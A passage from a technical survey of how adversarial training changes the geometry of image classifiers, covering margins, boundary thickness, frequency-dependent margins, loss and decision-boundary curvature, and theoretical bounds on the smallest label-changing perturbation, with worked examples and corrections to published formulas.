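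The minimum and average margins can move in opposite directions. Suppose one class has four points at $(4, 0)$ and one at $(0.5, 2)$, and the other has four at $(-4, 0)$ and one at $(-0.5, -2)$. A vertical boundary through the origin gives eight points a margin of 4 and two points a margin of 0.5. Tilting the boundary by 45 degrees to the line $x + y = 0$ changes these margins to 2.8 and 1.8. The minimum margin more than triples, but the average falls from 3.3 to 2.6. The tilt raises robust accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent for a perturbation budget of 1, but lowers it from 80 per cent to zero for a budget of 3.

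Wu and Yu saw the same trade-off in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and concluded that the average margin is the better indicator of robustness. For these networks, they estimated the margin by dividing the logit difference by the steepest slope found at random points nearby. The estimate would be a lower bound on the margin if the sampling always found the steepest slope, but random sampling can miss it.

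Their margin estimates sometimes conflict with their attack results. For one ordinarily trained MNIST network, they report an average $\ell_2$ margin of 1.01 but an accuracy of 87.5 per cent under PGD with a budget of 2. If 87.5 per cent of the margins were above 2, the average would be at least 1.75. PGD probably missed adversarial examples for this network, since it reduced the accuracy of another ordinarily trained MNIST network in the same paper to 22.6 per cent at the same budget.

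Neither the minimum nor the average margin is much help in ranking adversarially trained networks by robustness. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture against PGD on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as learning rate and training length. The minimum margin was almost zero for every network, because a few images always lie very close to the boundary. The average margin, which they approximated along the direction of an attack, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

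They proposed boundary thickness instead. It requires an image $x_r$ with predicted class $i$ and an adversarial example $x_s$ with predicted class $j$. Let $g = p_i - p_j$ be the difference between the two class probabilities. Thickness is the length of the part of the straight line between $x_r$ and $x_s$ on which $g$ lies between two chosen values, averaged over many such pairs:

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt \,\right], \qquad x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s$$

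If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, this length is the margin of $x_r$. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so their measure is the distance over which the network goes from undecided to fairly confident. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap in robust accuracy between training and test images.

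Unlike the margin, thickness depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, the thickness with these values is about $1.95/\|w\|_2$. Doubling the weights and the offset halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Thickness may therefore predict robustness partly because less robust networks tend to be overconfident. It also means that a thick boundary does not guarantee that an image is far from it.

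### Distances in fifty directions

A margin gives the distance to the nearest boundary point but not to the boundary in other directions. Paiton and colleagues measured both for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Each measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance.

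Their main comparison was between two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The table gives the accuracy that remained when they perturbed images only along the nearest direction, or only along the tenth:

| Perturbation size ($\ell_2$) | Ordinary, nearest | Adversarial, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
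| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% | 10.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% | 0% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% | 0% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 17.3% |

In these results, boundary distances grow after adversarial training, although the paper's abstract can be read as saying that they shrink. Each percentage matches the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their label, so 65.4 per cent means that 72 images kept theirs. The average distance found is the area under the curve of these shares, so the table implies that it was at most 0.19 for the ordinary network and at least 0.63 for the adversarially trained one, more than three times as large.

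In both networks, the distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and most of the growth came in the first few directions. The boundary must bend to produce this pattern, because if the region of the correct class had one flat side for each of the nine other classes, an exact search would find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach the boundary. Paiton and colleagues also measured this bending and found less of it after adversarial training.

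They also sampled random combinations of the 50 directions to see how far away the boundary was between them. It was usually not much farther than along the directions themselves, and its distance varied less in the adversarially trained network. However, they left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which excluded up to 60 per cent of the samples for the ordinary network and up to 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. This probably makes the boundary look closer than it is.

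The distances depended much less on architecture than on training. With ordinary training, the larger WideResNet-70 had almost the same distances as ResNet-50. With adversarial training, it had somewhat larger distances than ResNet-50, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest. Paiton and colleagues tested only one training run of each CIFAR-10 network, but five runs of each MNIST network gave similar results. On MNIST, accuracy under a perturbation of length 2 in the nearest direction was 1.8 per cent after ordinary training and 69.0 per cent after adversarial training.

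Adversarial training also changed which classes lay near each image. For each image, Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong labels found along the 50 directions and computed their entropy, which is higher when the labels are more varied and more evenly spread. In the ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and lowered it for birds and ships. The researchers interpret this as a weaker link between closeness in input space and similarity in meaning.

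The evidence that adversarial training makes neighbouring classes more varied is weaker than the evidence that it increases distances to the boundary. In the WideResNet-70 networks, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. In ResNet-50, the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. Entropy for cats rose in one architecture and fell in the other. Perturbations can still be meaningful when the neighbouring classes are more varied. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, some perturbations that changed the predicted class from ship to car added shapes resembling wheels.

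### Margins by frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, chose directions by the kind of pattern they add to an image. The discrete cosine transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from low frequencies (broad changes in brightness) to high frequencies (fine detail). They restricted DeepFool's perturbations to one narrow band of frequencies at a time, which gives a separate $\ell_2$ margin for each band.

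Ordinary networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even across frequencies. Adversarial training increased margins at all frequencies, especially high ones. It used $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the boundary moved farthest in directions where the ordinary network's margin was already much larger than the training budget. The attack also did not perturb images in those directions. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations that PGD produced during training were almost entirely low-frequency.

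Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this through the features a network uses to tell classes apart. In their account, a network forms boundaries only along directions that help it separate the training data, and hardly responds to changes in other directions. Adversarial training makes some features useless, and the boundaries that depended on them disappear. This can also remove useful information. Their 121-layer CIFAR-10 network classified 93.0 per cent of unperturbed images correctly after ordinary training and 82.9 per cent after adversarial training.

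### Evidence about cause

When researchers train the same architecture in two ways and change nothing else, any difference in margins is probably due to the training. But the comparison does not show how the training changed the margins. The loss could have become less steep or less curved, or the network could have stopped using some features, and adversarial training may change all of these together. Larger margins accompany robustness by definition, so finding the two together does not help identify the mechanism.

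To isolate the effect of the training data's features, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, so the original pattern had come from the data and not just from the architecture or the training algorithm.

In another experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed became almost insensitive to high-frequency changes. A network already trained on the original images also lost almost all of this sensitivity after a few more epochs on the filtered ones. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 points, so the network had been using high-frequency features that it largely did not need.

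Adversarial training moves the training images only slightly, so their explanation also depends on small shifts having large effects. They tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where either of two features could separate the classes. The large feature required a boundary that switched back and forth many times, while the small one needed only a single flat boundary. When the small feature's size was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the large one. Above 0.5, it changed abruptly to using the small feature and the flat boundary. Test accuracy was 100 per cent in both cases.

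These experiments show that features in the data determine where an ordinary network places its boundary, and that small shifts can change which features it uses. The evidence that adversarial training works in the same way is less direct, because the experiments did not vary the features and the training method independently to test whether the high-frequency margins still grew.

In one experiment, researchers replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool and continued training an ordinary network. Accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. The boundary moved much farther from these 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but its distance from 1,000 unmodified training images changed far less. A few perturbed examples can thus reshape the boundary nearby, but the experiment does not explain why full adversarial training also enlarges the margins of images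 outside the training set.

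## Measured curvature of standard and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training lowers the curvature of both the loss and the decision boundary. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss at test images, and Paiton and colleagues later computed the curvature of the boundary. The two measurements are not interchangeable, because a network can have a sharply curved loss and a flat boundary.

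### The 2018 curvature profiles

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the curvature profile of the loss before and after fine-tuning on DeepFool examples. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

The input Hessian has about 9.4 million entries for these images. Computing all of them is expensive, but multiplying the Hessian by a single vector is cheap. For a direction $z$, the product $Hz$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along $z$:

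$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Each product needs only two gradients, one at the image and one a short step $h$ away.

The formula becomes exact as $h$ shrinks to zero, but the researchers deliberately kept $h$ finite. Networks like ResNet-18 use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the function bends sharply a short distance away.

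Suppose a function has slope 1 up to a joint at distance 0.1 from the image, and slope 3 beyond it. The exact second derivative at the image is 0. Estimating curvature from the change in slope over a step of 0.2, which crosses the joint, gives $(3-1)/0.2 = 10$. A step of 1 gives 2, and a step of 0.05 gives 0. A useful step is therefore about as long as the perturbations of interest. The 2018 paper does not report the step size used for its profiles, so their absolute values are hard to compare with other measurements.

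Even with a vanishingly small step, a ReLU network's loss would have some curvature, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. With ten classes, the cross-entropy contributes at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, all positive. Any other curvature in the profile comes from the finite step crossing boundaries between the network's linear regions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the profile over 100 random test images. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature on both datasets. They give the profiles only as plotted curves, without numbers, so the size of the reduction has to be read from the plots.

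### Attacks on a nearly linear loss

The same paper tested whether the lower curvature made a practical difference to attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network under four attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness levels:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool ($\ell_\infty$ version) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
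| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Replacing FGSM with 20-step PGD lowered accuracy by 37.8 points on the original network but by only 4.1 points on the fine-tuned one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the fine-tuned network is more robust but simple attacks work nearly as well on it as complex ones. A nearly linear loss would produce this result, since an attacker then gains little by recomputing the gradient.

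This is indirect evidence of lower curvature, but unlike the profiles, it does not depend on a choice of $h$, because the attacks evaluate the loss at the scale of the perturbation budget.

DeepFool provides a similar test on a larger network, since it would need only one step if the logits were exactly linear. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two versions of ResNet-50. It took a median of 4 steps and a maximum of 15 after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the median fell to 2 and the maximum to 4, even though the perturbations that fooled the network were about 17 times as long (3.618 against 0.209 in $\ell_2$ norm).

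Rahmati and colleagues also compared attacks that use only the predicted label. One of them, GeoDA, assumes that the boundary is nearly flat near the image. On the ordinary network, its perturbations were about as long as those of HopSkipJump, a competing attack. On the adversarially trained network, they were much shorter than HopSkipJump's with the same number of queries. This suggests that the flat-boundary assumption fits the adversarially trained network better, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

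### Loss curvature and boundary curvature

A linear classifier shows why a curved loss does not imply a curved boundary. Its boundary is exactly flat. For an image with label $+1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)})$, and its Hessian is

$$p(1-p)\,ww^\top$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, and its eigenvector points straight at the boundary.

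This curvature depends strongly on the scale of the weights. For a weight vector of length 4 and an image with a score of 2, the margin is 0.5 and the loss curvature at the image is about 1.7. Multiplying the weights and the offset by ten leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged, but it pushes the predicted probability so close to 1 that the curvature at the image falls to about 0.000003. At the boundary, where $p = 0.5$, the curvature rises from 4 to 400.

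For a non-linear network with two classes, let $F$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. The loss Hessian then has two parts:

$$H_\ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top - (1-p)\,H_F$$

Loss curvature has two parts. The first comes from the slope of the logits and is present even in a linear classifier. The second comes from the bending of the logits, and only this part can curve the boundary. Loss curvature can therefore fall because the logits bend less, because they are less steep, or because the network is more confident.

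One of the 2018 measurements hints at which part changed. For a theorem about the smallest perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the gradient of the loss with the direction of largest curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average absolute cosine between the two directions rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after fine-tuning. For two random directions it would be about 0.02. In a linear classifier it would be exactly 1, so we would expect a rise if the bending of the logits had shrunk relative to the first part. However, the logits can also bend along the gradient, so a high cosine does not prove this.

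The DeepFool results are better evidence that the logits themselves became more linear, because DeepFool uses logit differences rather than the loss, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its steps. But it tests linearity along a path from the image to the boundary, so it provides little information about how the boundary bends in the thousands of other directions.

The 2018 paper measures curvature only for the loss, but it also gives some evidence about the shape of the decision boundary. It shows two-dimensional sections of input space through an image, with one axis perpendicular to the boundary and the other in a random direction. The boundaries in these sections are flatter after fine-tuning.

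### A formula for boundary curvature

The principal curvatures of the boundary are the eigenvalues, for directions along the boundary, of the matrix

$$\frac{P\,H_F\,P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}, \qquad P = I - \frac{\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top}{\|\nabla F\|_2^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary. The matrix $P$ removes the part of a direction along the gradient and keeps the part along the boundary. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the effect of scaling the logits. For a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting matrix has 3,072 eigenvalues. The one for the gradient direction is always zero, and the other 3,071 are the principal curvatures.

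For example, the sphere of radius $R$ is the set of points where $F(x) = \|x\|_2^2 - R^2$ equals zero. The Hessian of $F$ is $2I$ and the gradient on the sphere has length $2R$, so every principal curvature is $2/(2R) = 1/R$. Multiplying $F$ by ten makes the Hessian $20I$ and the gradient length $20R$, but the curvature is still $1/R$.

Goldman (2005) reached the same results by a different method in *Curvature formulas for implicit curves and surfaces*. A sphere of radius $R$ in any number of dimensions has mean curvature of magnitude $1/R$. Multiplying $F$ by a positive factor doesn't change the curvature, but a negative factor reverses its sign because it reverses the gradient.

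### Were earlier formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues argue that two earlier formulas for boundary curvature were incorrect. The first is from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), in which Poole and colleagues studied how boundary curvature grows with depth in networks with random weights. The second is from Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019). Both formulas project the Hessian onto directions along the boundary, which Paiton and colleagues say cannot give the right curvatures. They tested the formulas on spheres in input spaces of 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with radii $R$ of 0.1, 1 and 10, where every principal curvature should be $1/R$.

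The formula above, from Poole and colleagues, is correct. With $n$ input values and radius $R$, its average error in the test is $1/(nR)$ in all nine cases, which is exactly the error from counting the zero eigenvalue along the gradient as a curvature. For example, with five input values and a radius of 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The four real curvatures have no error, and the zero produces the average of 0.2. Poole and colleagues counted one curvature fewer than the number of inputs.

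Averaging the curvatures given by the formula yields Goldman's general expression for mean curvature, apart from the sign convention. The formula also appears as an intermediate step in the derivation by Paiton and colleagues, who divide the Hessian by the gradient's length for directions along the surface.

The criticism of the thesis is partly justified. Moosavi Dezfooli prints $P = I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$, without dividing by the squared length of the gradient. This is a projection only when the gradient has length 1, so the printed formula is wrong in general. It is probably a misprint, since the thesis describes $P$ as the projection onto the tangent space. The test by Paiton and colleagues does not settle the matter, because its errors do not match the printed formula. For a circle of radius 1, defined by $\|x\|_2^2$, that formula gives eigenvalues of 1 and 9 and therefore an average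 error of 4, but they report 24.

Their own formula also contains an error as printed. They describe the boundary near a point by a function $g$ that gives the last input value in terms of the others. If the boundary is a level set of $f$, differentiating twice gives

$$\partial_{ij} g = -\frac{1}{\partial_n f}\Big[\partial_{ij} f + \partial_{ni} f\,\partial_j g + \partial_{nj} f\,\partial_i g + \partial_{nn} f\,\partial_i g\,\partial_j g\Big]$$

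The printed version has $\partial_{nj} f$ in both middle terms. Swapping $i$ and $j$ then changes the result, which is impossible for the second derivatives of a smooth function. Checking the formula on a sphere does not reveal the error, because all the sphere's mixed second derivatives are zero.

The saddle-shaped surface $x_3 + x_2 + x_1x_3 = 0$ has principal curvatures of 0.5 and −0.5 at the origin. The projection formula gives these values, but the newer formula, as printed, gives 0 and 0, as if the surface were flat.

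The measurements may still be correct. The error disappears if the axes are rotated so that the last one points along the gradient, because all first derivatives of $g$ are then zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest a rotation to make the calculation more stable, but do not specify which one. They report that their code gave the right curvatures for other known surfaces. Their results are therefore usable, but they depend on code that the printed formula does not describe correctly.

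### Boundary curvature before and after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with ELUs instead of ReLUs. ELUs curve for negative inputs, so the network has useful second derivatives without a finite step. This substitution had little effect on accuracy. They measured curvature around 50 correctly classified test images, at boundary points in up to ten perpendicular adversarial directions per image.

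Mean curvature is the average of all principal curvatures at a point. Its magnitude was larger on the part of the decision boundary between a test image and its adversarial examples than on the part between two test images. Adversarial training flattened both parts, especially the first, which lies closer to the images.

The boundary had little curvature in subspaces spanned by random directions and much more in subspaces spanned by the adversarial directions. The difference between the two networks was also much larger in the adversarial subspaces, so a random cross-section can miss most of the effect of adversarial training.

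This agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary networks have a few strongly curved directions that are shared across images. Moosavi Dezfooli took the 200 most curved shared directions of two CIFAR-10 networks and measured the fraction of a perturbation's length that lay within them. The fraction was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial perturbations on the two networks, 0.25 for random noise, and about 0.1 for the difference between two natural images. The most curved of these directions look like small patches of stripes.

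The larger WideResNet-70 gave similar curvature results, but Paiton and colleagues could measure only 10 images and eight directions for it. Curvatures were smaller overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, except that the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved on MNIST within the adversarial subspaces.

Comparisons between datasets or training methods also depend on the margin. Curvature has units of one over length, so the same curvature matters more when the boundary is farther away. Suppose the boundary is at distance $r$ from an image and bends towards it with curvature $\kappa$. Moving sideways by $r$ brings the boundary closer by about $\kappa r^2/2$, a fraction $\kappa r/2$ of the margin. With a curvature of 0.5, this fraction is 5 per cent for a margin of 0.2 and 25 per cent for a margin of 1.

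The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the distance measurements had margins more than three times as large as those of the standard one. If its curvature fell by less than that factor, its boundary would be flatter in absolute terms but not relative to the margin. Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures without scaling them by the margin, so their results establish only the absolute decrease.

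### Boundaries that bend towards or away from an image

The sign of a principal curvature matters for robustness. Paiton and colleagues call curvature positive where the boundary bends towards the image, like a sphere enclosing it, and negative where the boundary bends away, like a ball seen from outside. When $F$ is positive on the image's side, this convention reverses the sign of the eigenvalues in the formula above.

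Every boundary point examined had curvature of both signs, but in the ordinary network the mean curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. This complicates the idea that curvature makes networks vulnerable by bringing the boundary closer. A boundary that bends away from the image is harder to reach by moving sideways than a flat one at the same distance, so flattening it would bring those parts of the boundary closer to the image.

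Negative mean curvature therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks are fragile. A few directions of strong positive curvature still could, because they can have little effect on an average over 3,071 directions. Testing this explanation requires measuring the positive curvatures in the directions that attacks use, rather than the mean or overall size of the curvatures.

Positive curvature also has a limit that depends on the margin. If the nearest boundary point is at distance $r$, the boundary cannot bend towards the image with a curvature above $1/r$, because another boundary point would then be nearer. The limit is about 5.3 for a margin of 0.19, a high estimate of the average in the ordinary ResNet-50, and about 1.6 for a margin of 0.63, a low estimate of the average after adversarial training. Larger margins therefore lower the maximum positive curvature, and part of any measured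 flattening may result from the larger distance. Negative curvature has no such limit, which may also shift the average curvature at the nearest boundary points towards negative values.

Earlier work also found an asymmetry, but its direction is unclear. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported that boundaries near natural images were biased towards negative curvature across many networks and datasets. Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis repeats this finding, but its formula for curvature lacks the minus sign that Paiton and colleagues use, so "negative" may refer to the opposite shape. The thesis is also inconsistent, describing the average curvature near natural images as negative in the text but listing it as positive in a table for 97 per cent of images on one network and 94 per cent on the other.

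The asymmetry is probably real, since the sign was the same for nearly all natural images and reversed for nearly all perturbed ones. Moosavi Dezfooli used it to detect adversarial examples. But these measurements covered only standard networks, so they cannot show how adversarial training changes the asymmetry.

### Other networks and other kinds of curvature

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimated the boundary curvature of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For every architecture tested, the standard classifier had a more curved boundary than the robust ones. This held for classifiers made robust in either the $\ell_\infty$ or the $\ell_2$ norm, although the study grouped its curvature measurements by $\ell_2$ distance.

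Among the robust classifiers, lower curvature also correlated with higher robust accuracy. The study concludes that higher curvature makes a classifier more vulnerable, but a correlation cannot establish this. More robust classifiers also have larger margins, and the margin limits how sharply the boundary can bend towards an image at the boundary point nearest that image.

Research on video measures a different kind of curvature: how sharply the path traced by a network's internal representations turns from one frame to the next. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* found that most adversarially trained networks made this path straighter than the path of the original frames. Networks that were robust to image corruptions did not, and neither did a ResNet-50 designed to withstand small shifts of the image, although its path was slightly straighter than that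 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Straighter paths seem to accompany adversarial robustness in particular, but they can occur whether or not the decision boundary is flat.

For text, *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measured curvature as how sharply a sequence of words turns in a network's representation. Average curvature was at least 30 per cent higher for adversarial prompts than for harmless ones in the layers of a convolutional network, but only about 10 per cent higher in the word embeddings (5.42 against 4.91). The paper compared types of prompt rather than ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it provides no evidence on whether adversarial training flattens the decision boundaries of language models.

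## What can be proved about curvature and the smallest perturbation

Adversarially trained networks have larger margins and lower curvature, but measuring both does not show that one produces the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) linked the two theoretically by approximating the loss near an image as quadratic. Under this approximation, they derived upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows, provided the gradient and the loss at the image stay the same.

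### Two bounds from a quadratic loss

Take a correctly classified image $x$ and let $t$ be the loss at which the label changes, which is $\log 2$ for two classes with cross-entropy. The loss gap is $c = t - \ell(x)$, the amount by which an attacker must raise the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x$, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ (assumed not to be negative), and $q$ the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a perturbation $r$ changes the label when

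$$g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r \ge c$$

For a perturbation of length $\alpha$, the first term is at most $\|g\|\alpha$ and the second at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$. The label therefore cannot change until $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$ reaches $c$, which gives the lower bound.

For the upper bound, move along $q$, choosing the sign so that the slope is not negative. The loss then rises by exactly $|g^\top q|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, and the label changes when this reaches $c$. The smallest perturbation $r^*$ cannot be longer than this one. Solving the two quadratic equations gives

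$$\frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2\nu c}} \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{2c}{|g^\top q| + \sqrt{(g^\top q)^2 + 2\nu c}}$$

In the paper, the same bounds have $\nu$ in the denominator, which makes it easier to see that more curvature or a steeper slope lowers them.

With $c = 1$, a gradient of length 1 and a component of 0.5 along $q$, the bounds are:

| Largest eigenvalue $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
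|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Reducing the curvature from 24 to 12 adds only 0.08 to the lower bound, while reducing it from 4 to 0 adds 0.5. At high curvature both bounds approach $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, so the slope has little effect on them.

In the two-variable example from the beginning, $0.3 + u + v + 5u^2$ with a threshold of 0.7, the lower bound on the margin is 0.175 and the upper bound is 0.2. The actual margin is about 0.19.

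Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified version:

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3} \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{c}{|g^\top q|}$$

With $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 1, the simplified lower bound is $1 - 2\nu$, which reaches zero at $\nu = 0.5$, where the full lower bound is 0.83. The simplified upper bound does not contain $\nu$, so only the full upper bound falls as curvature rises.

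### How tight the bounds are

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along $q$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine between the gradient and $q$ of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. With $c = 1$, a gradient of length 1 and $\nu = 4$, the smallest perturbation has a size between 0.50 and 0.61 if the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 if it is 0.90. At very low curvature, the upper bound is 2.3 times the lower one in the first case and 1.1 times in the second.

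Better alignment makes the theorem more precise but does not make the network more robust. With everything else fixed, it lowers the upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because slope and curvature then raise the loss in the same direction.

Even tight bounds on the quadratic approximation can be wrong about the network. In the earlier example, a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 4, and an image has a score of 2 and a margin of 0.5. The gradient lies exactly along $q$, so the two bounds coincide at 0.58, which puts the lower bound above the true margin. Multiplying the weights and offset by ten leaves the margin at 0.5 but raises both bounds to about 650, because the loss at the image is now almost flat and does not reflect how close the boundary is.

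Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Hessian with a finite step for their curvature profiles, which makes this kind of failure less likely. But they did not bound the approximation error, so the theorem cannot certify that a real network is robust.

The theorem also covers only two classes. With ten classes, the true class can have a probability below one half and still be the most likely, so a loss of $\log 2$ does not guarantee a wrong label. The upper bound then no longer applies, but the lower bound still does, within the quadratic approximation.

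### The local linearity measure

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid the quadratic assumption by using the local linearity measure:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top g \right|$$

For every allowed perturbation $\delta$,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top g| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$$

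The proof applies the triangle inequality to the change in loss, which is $\delta^\top g$ plus a remainder whose absolute value is at most $\gamma$ by definition. The loss therefore changes by at most $|\delta^\top g| + \gamma$. Within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, $|\delta^\top g|$ is at most $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, so no allowed perturbation changes the label if $\epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma < c$.

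In the two-variable example, a budget of 0.1 gives $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$, which is below the gap of 0.4, so the point is safe. A budget of 0.2 gives 0.6, and the perturbation $(0.2, 0.2)$ does change the label.

This measure is not misleadingly small for the rescaled linear classifier. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.6, just enough to cross the boundary, the loss rises from almost zero to about 4 while the linear approximation stays near zero, so $\gamma$ is about 4. The maximum is hard to find, however. Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 gradient steps, which can miss the worst perturbation and underestimate $\gamma$.

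Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn a similar inequality into a bound on distance. The bound requires a large loss gap, a small gradient and a small linearization error. For the linearization error, they use the largest value over all images. They estimate this maximum statistically, so their bounds are also approximate and fail on some images.

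For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average estimated $\ell_2$ bound was 0, while attacks needed an average distance of 0.12. After adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the bound was 0.55 and the attack distance 0.74. One would expect this if adversarial training makes the loss more linear. On ImageNet, however, the bound for an ordinary network was also close to the attack distance (0.5 against 0.55).

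### Can local linearity be enough?

Qin and colleagues argue that a low loss and a small $\gamma$ are enough for robustness, without a separate limit on the gradient. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so the loss should bend if a perturbation moves the logits far. A loss that does not bend therefore suggests that the logits have hardly moved.

To make this precise, they approximate the loss by a quadratic that treats the logits as linear in the input but keeps the curvature of the cross-entropy. Writing $e(\delta)$ for the error of this approximation, they prove

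$$|\delta^\top g| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma + |e(\delta)|\big)}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. This brings back a quadratic approximation, and they do not show that its error is small. If it is zero and $p_y = 0.9$, the bound guarantees the label for $\gamma$ up to about 0.10.

For cross-entropy a simpler argument needs no approximation. The loss is never negative, and if the budget allows $\delta$ it also allows $-\delta$. Therefore

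$$0 \le \ell(x-\delta) \le \ell(x) - \delta^\top g + \gamma$$

so $\delta^\top g$ is at most $\ell(x) + \gamma$, and the loss at $x+\delta$ is at most $2\ell(x) + 2\gamma$. If $\ell(x) + \gamma$ is below $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, or about 0.35, no allowed perturbation changes the label. At $p_y = 0.9$ this permits $\gamma$ up to 0.24. It works only when $p_y$ is above about 0.71, since otherwise the loss alone exceeds the limit.

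Qin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\gamma$ as the only penalty, and it kept 44.5 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack. On ImageNet, penalising the gradient term as well worked better.

### Flat but fragile, curved but safe

A nearly linear loss throughout the budget, together with a low loss at the image, does imply robustness. Weaker kinds of flatness do not.

A flat boundary can be arbitrarily close to the data, because changing a linear classifier's offset can move its boundary towards an image without bending it. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to fool a logistic regression model almost completely, and that model's boundary was also flat.

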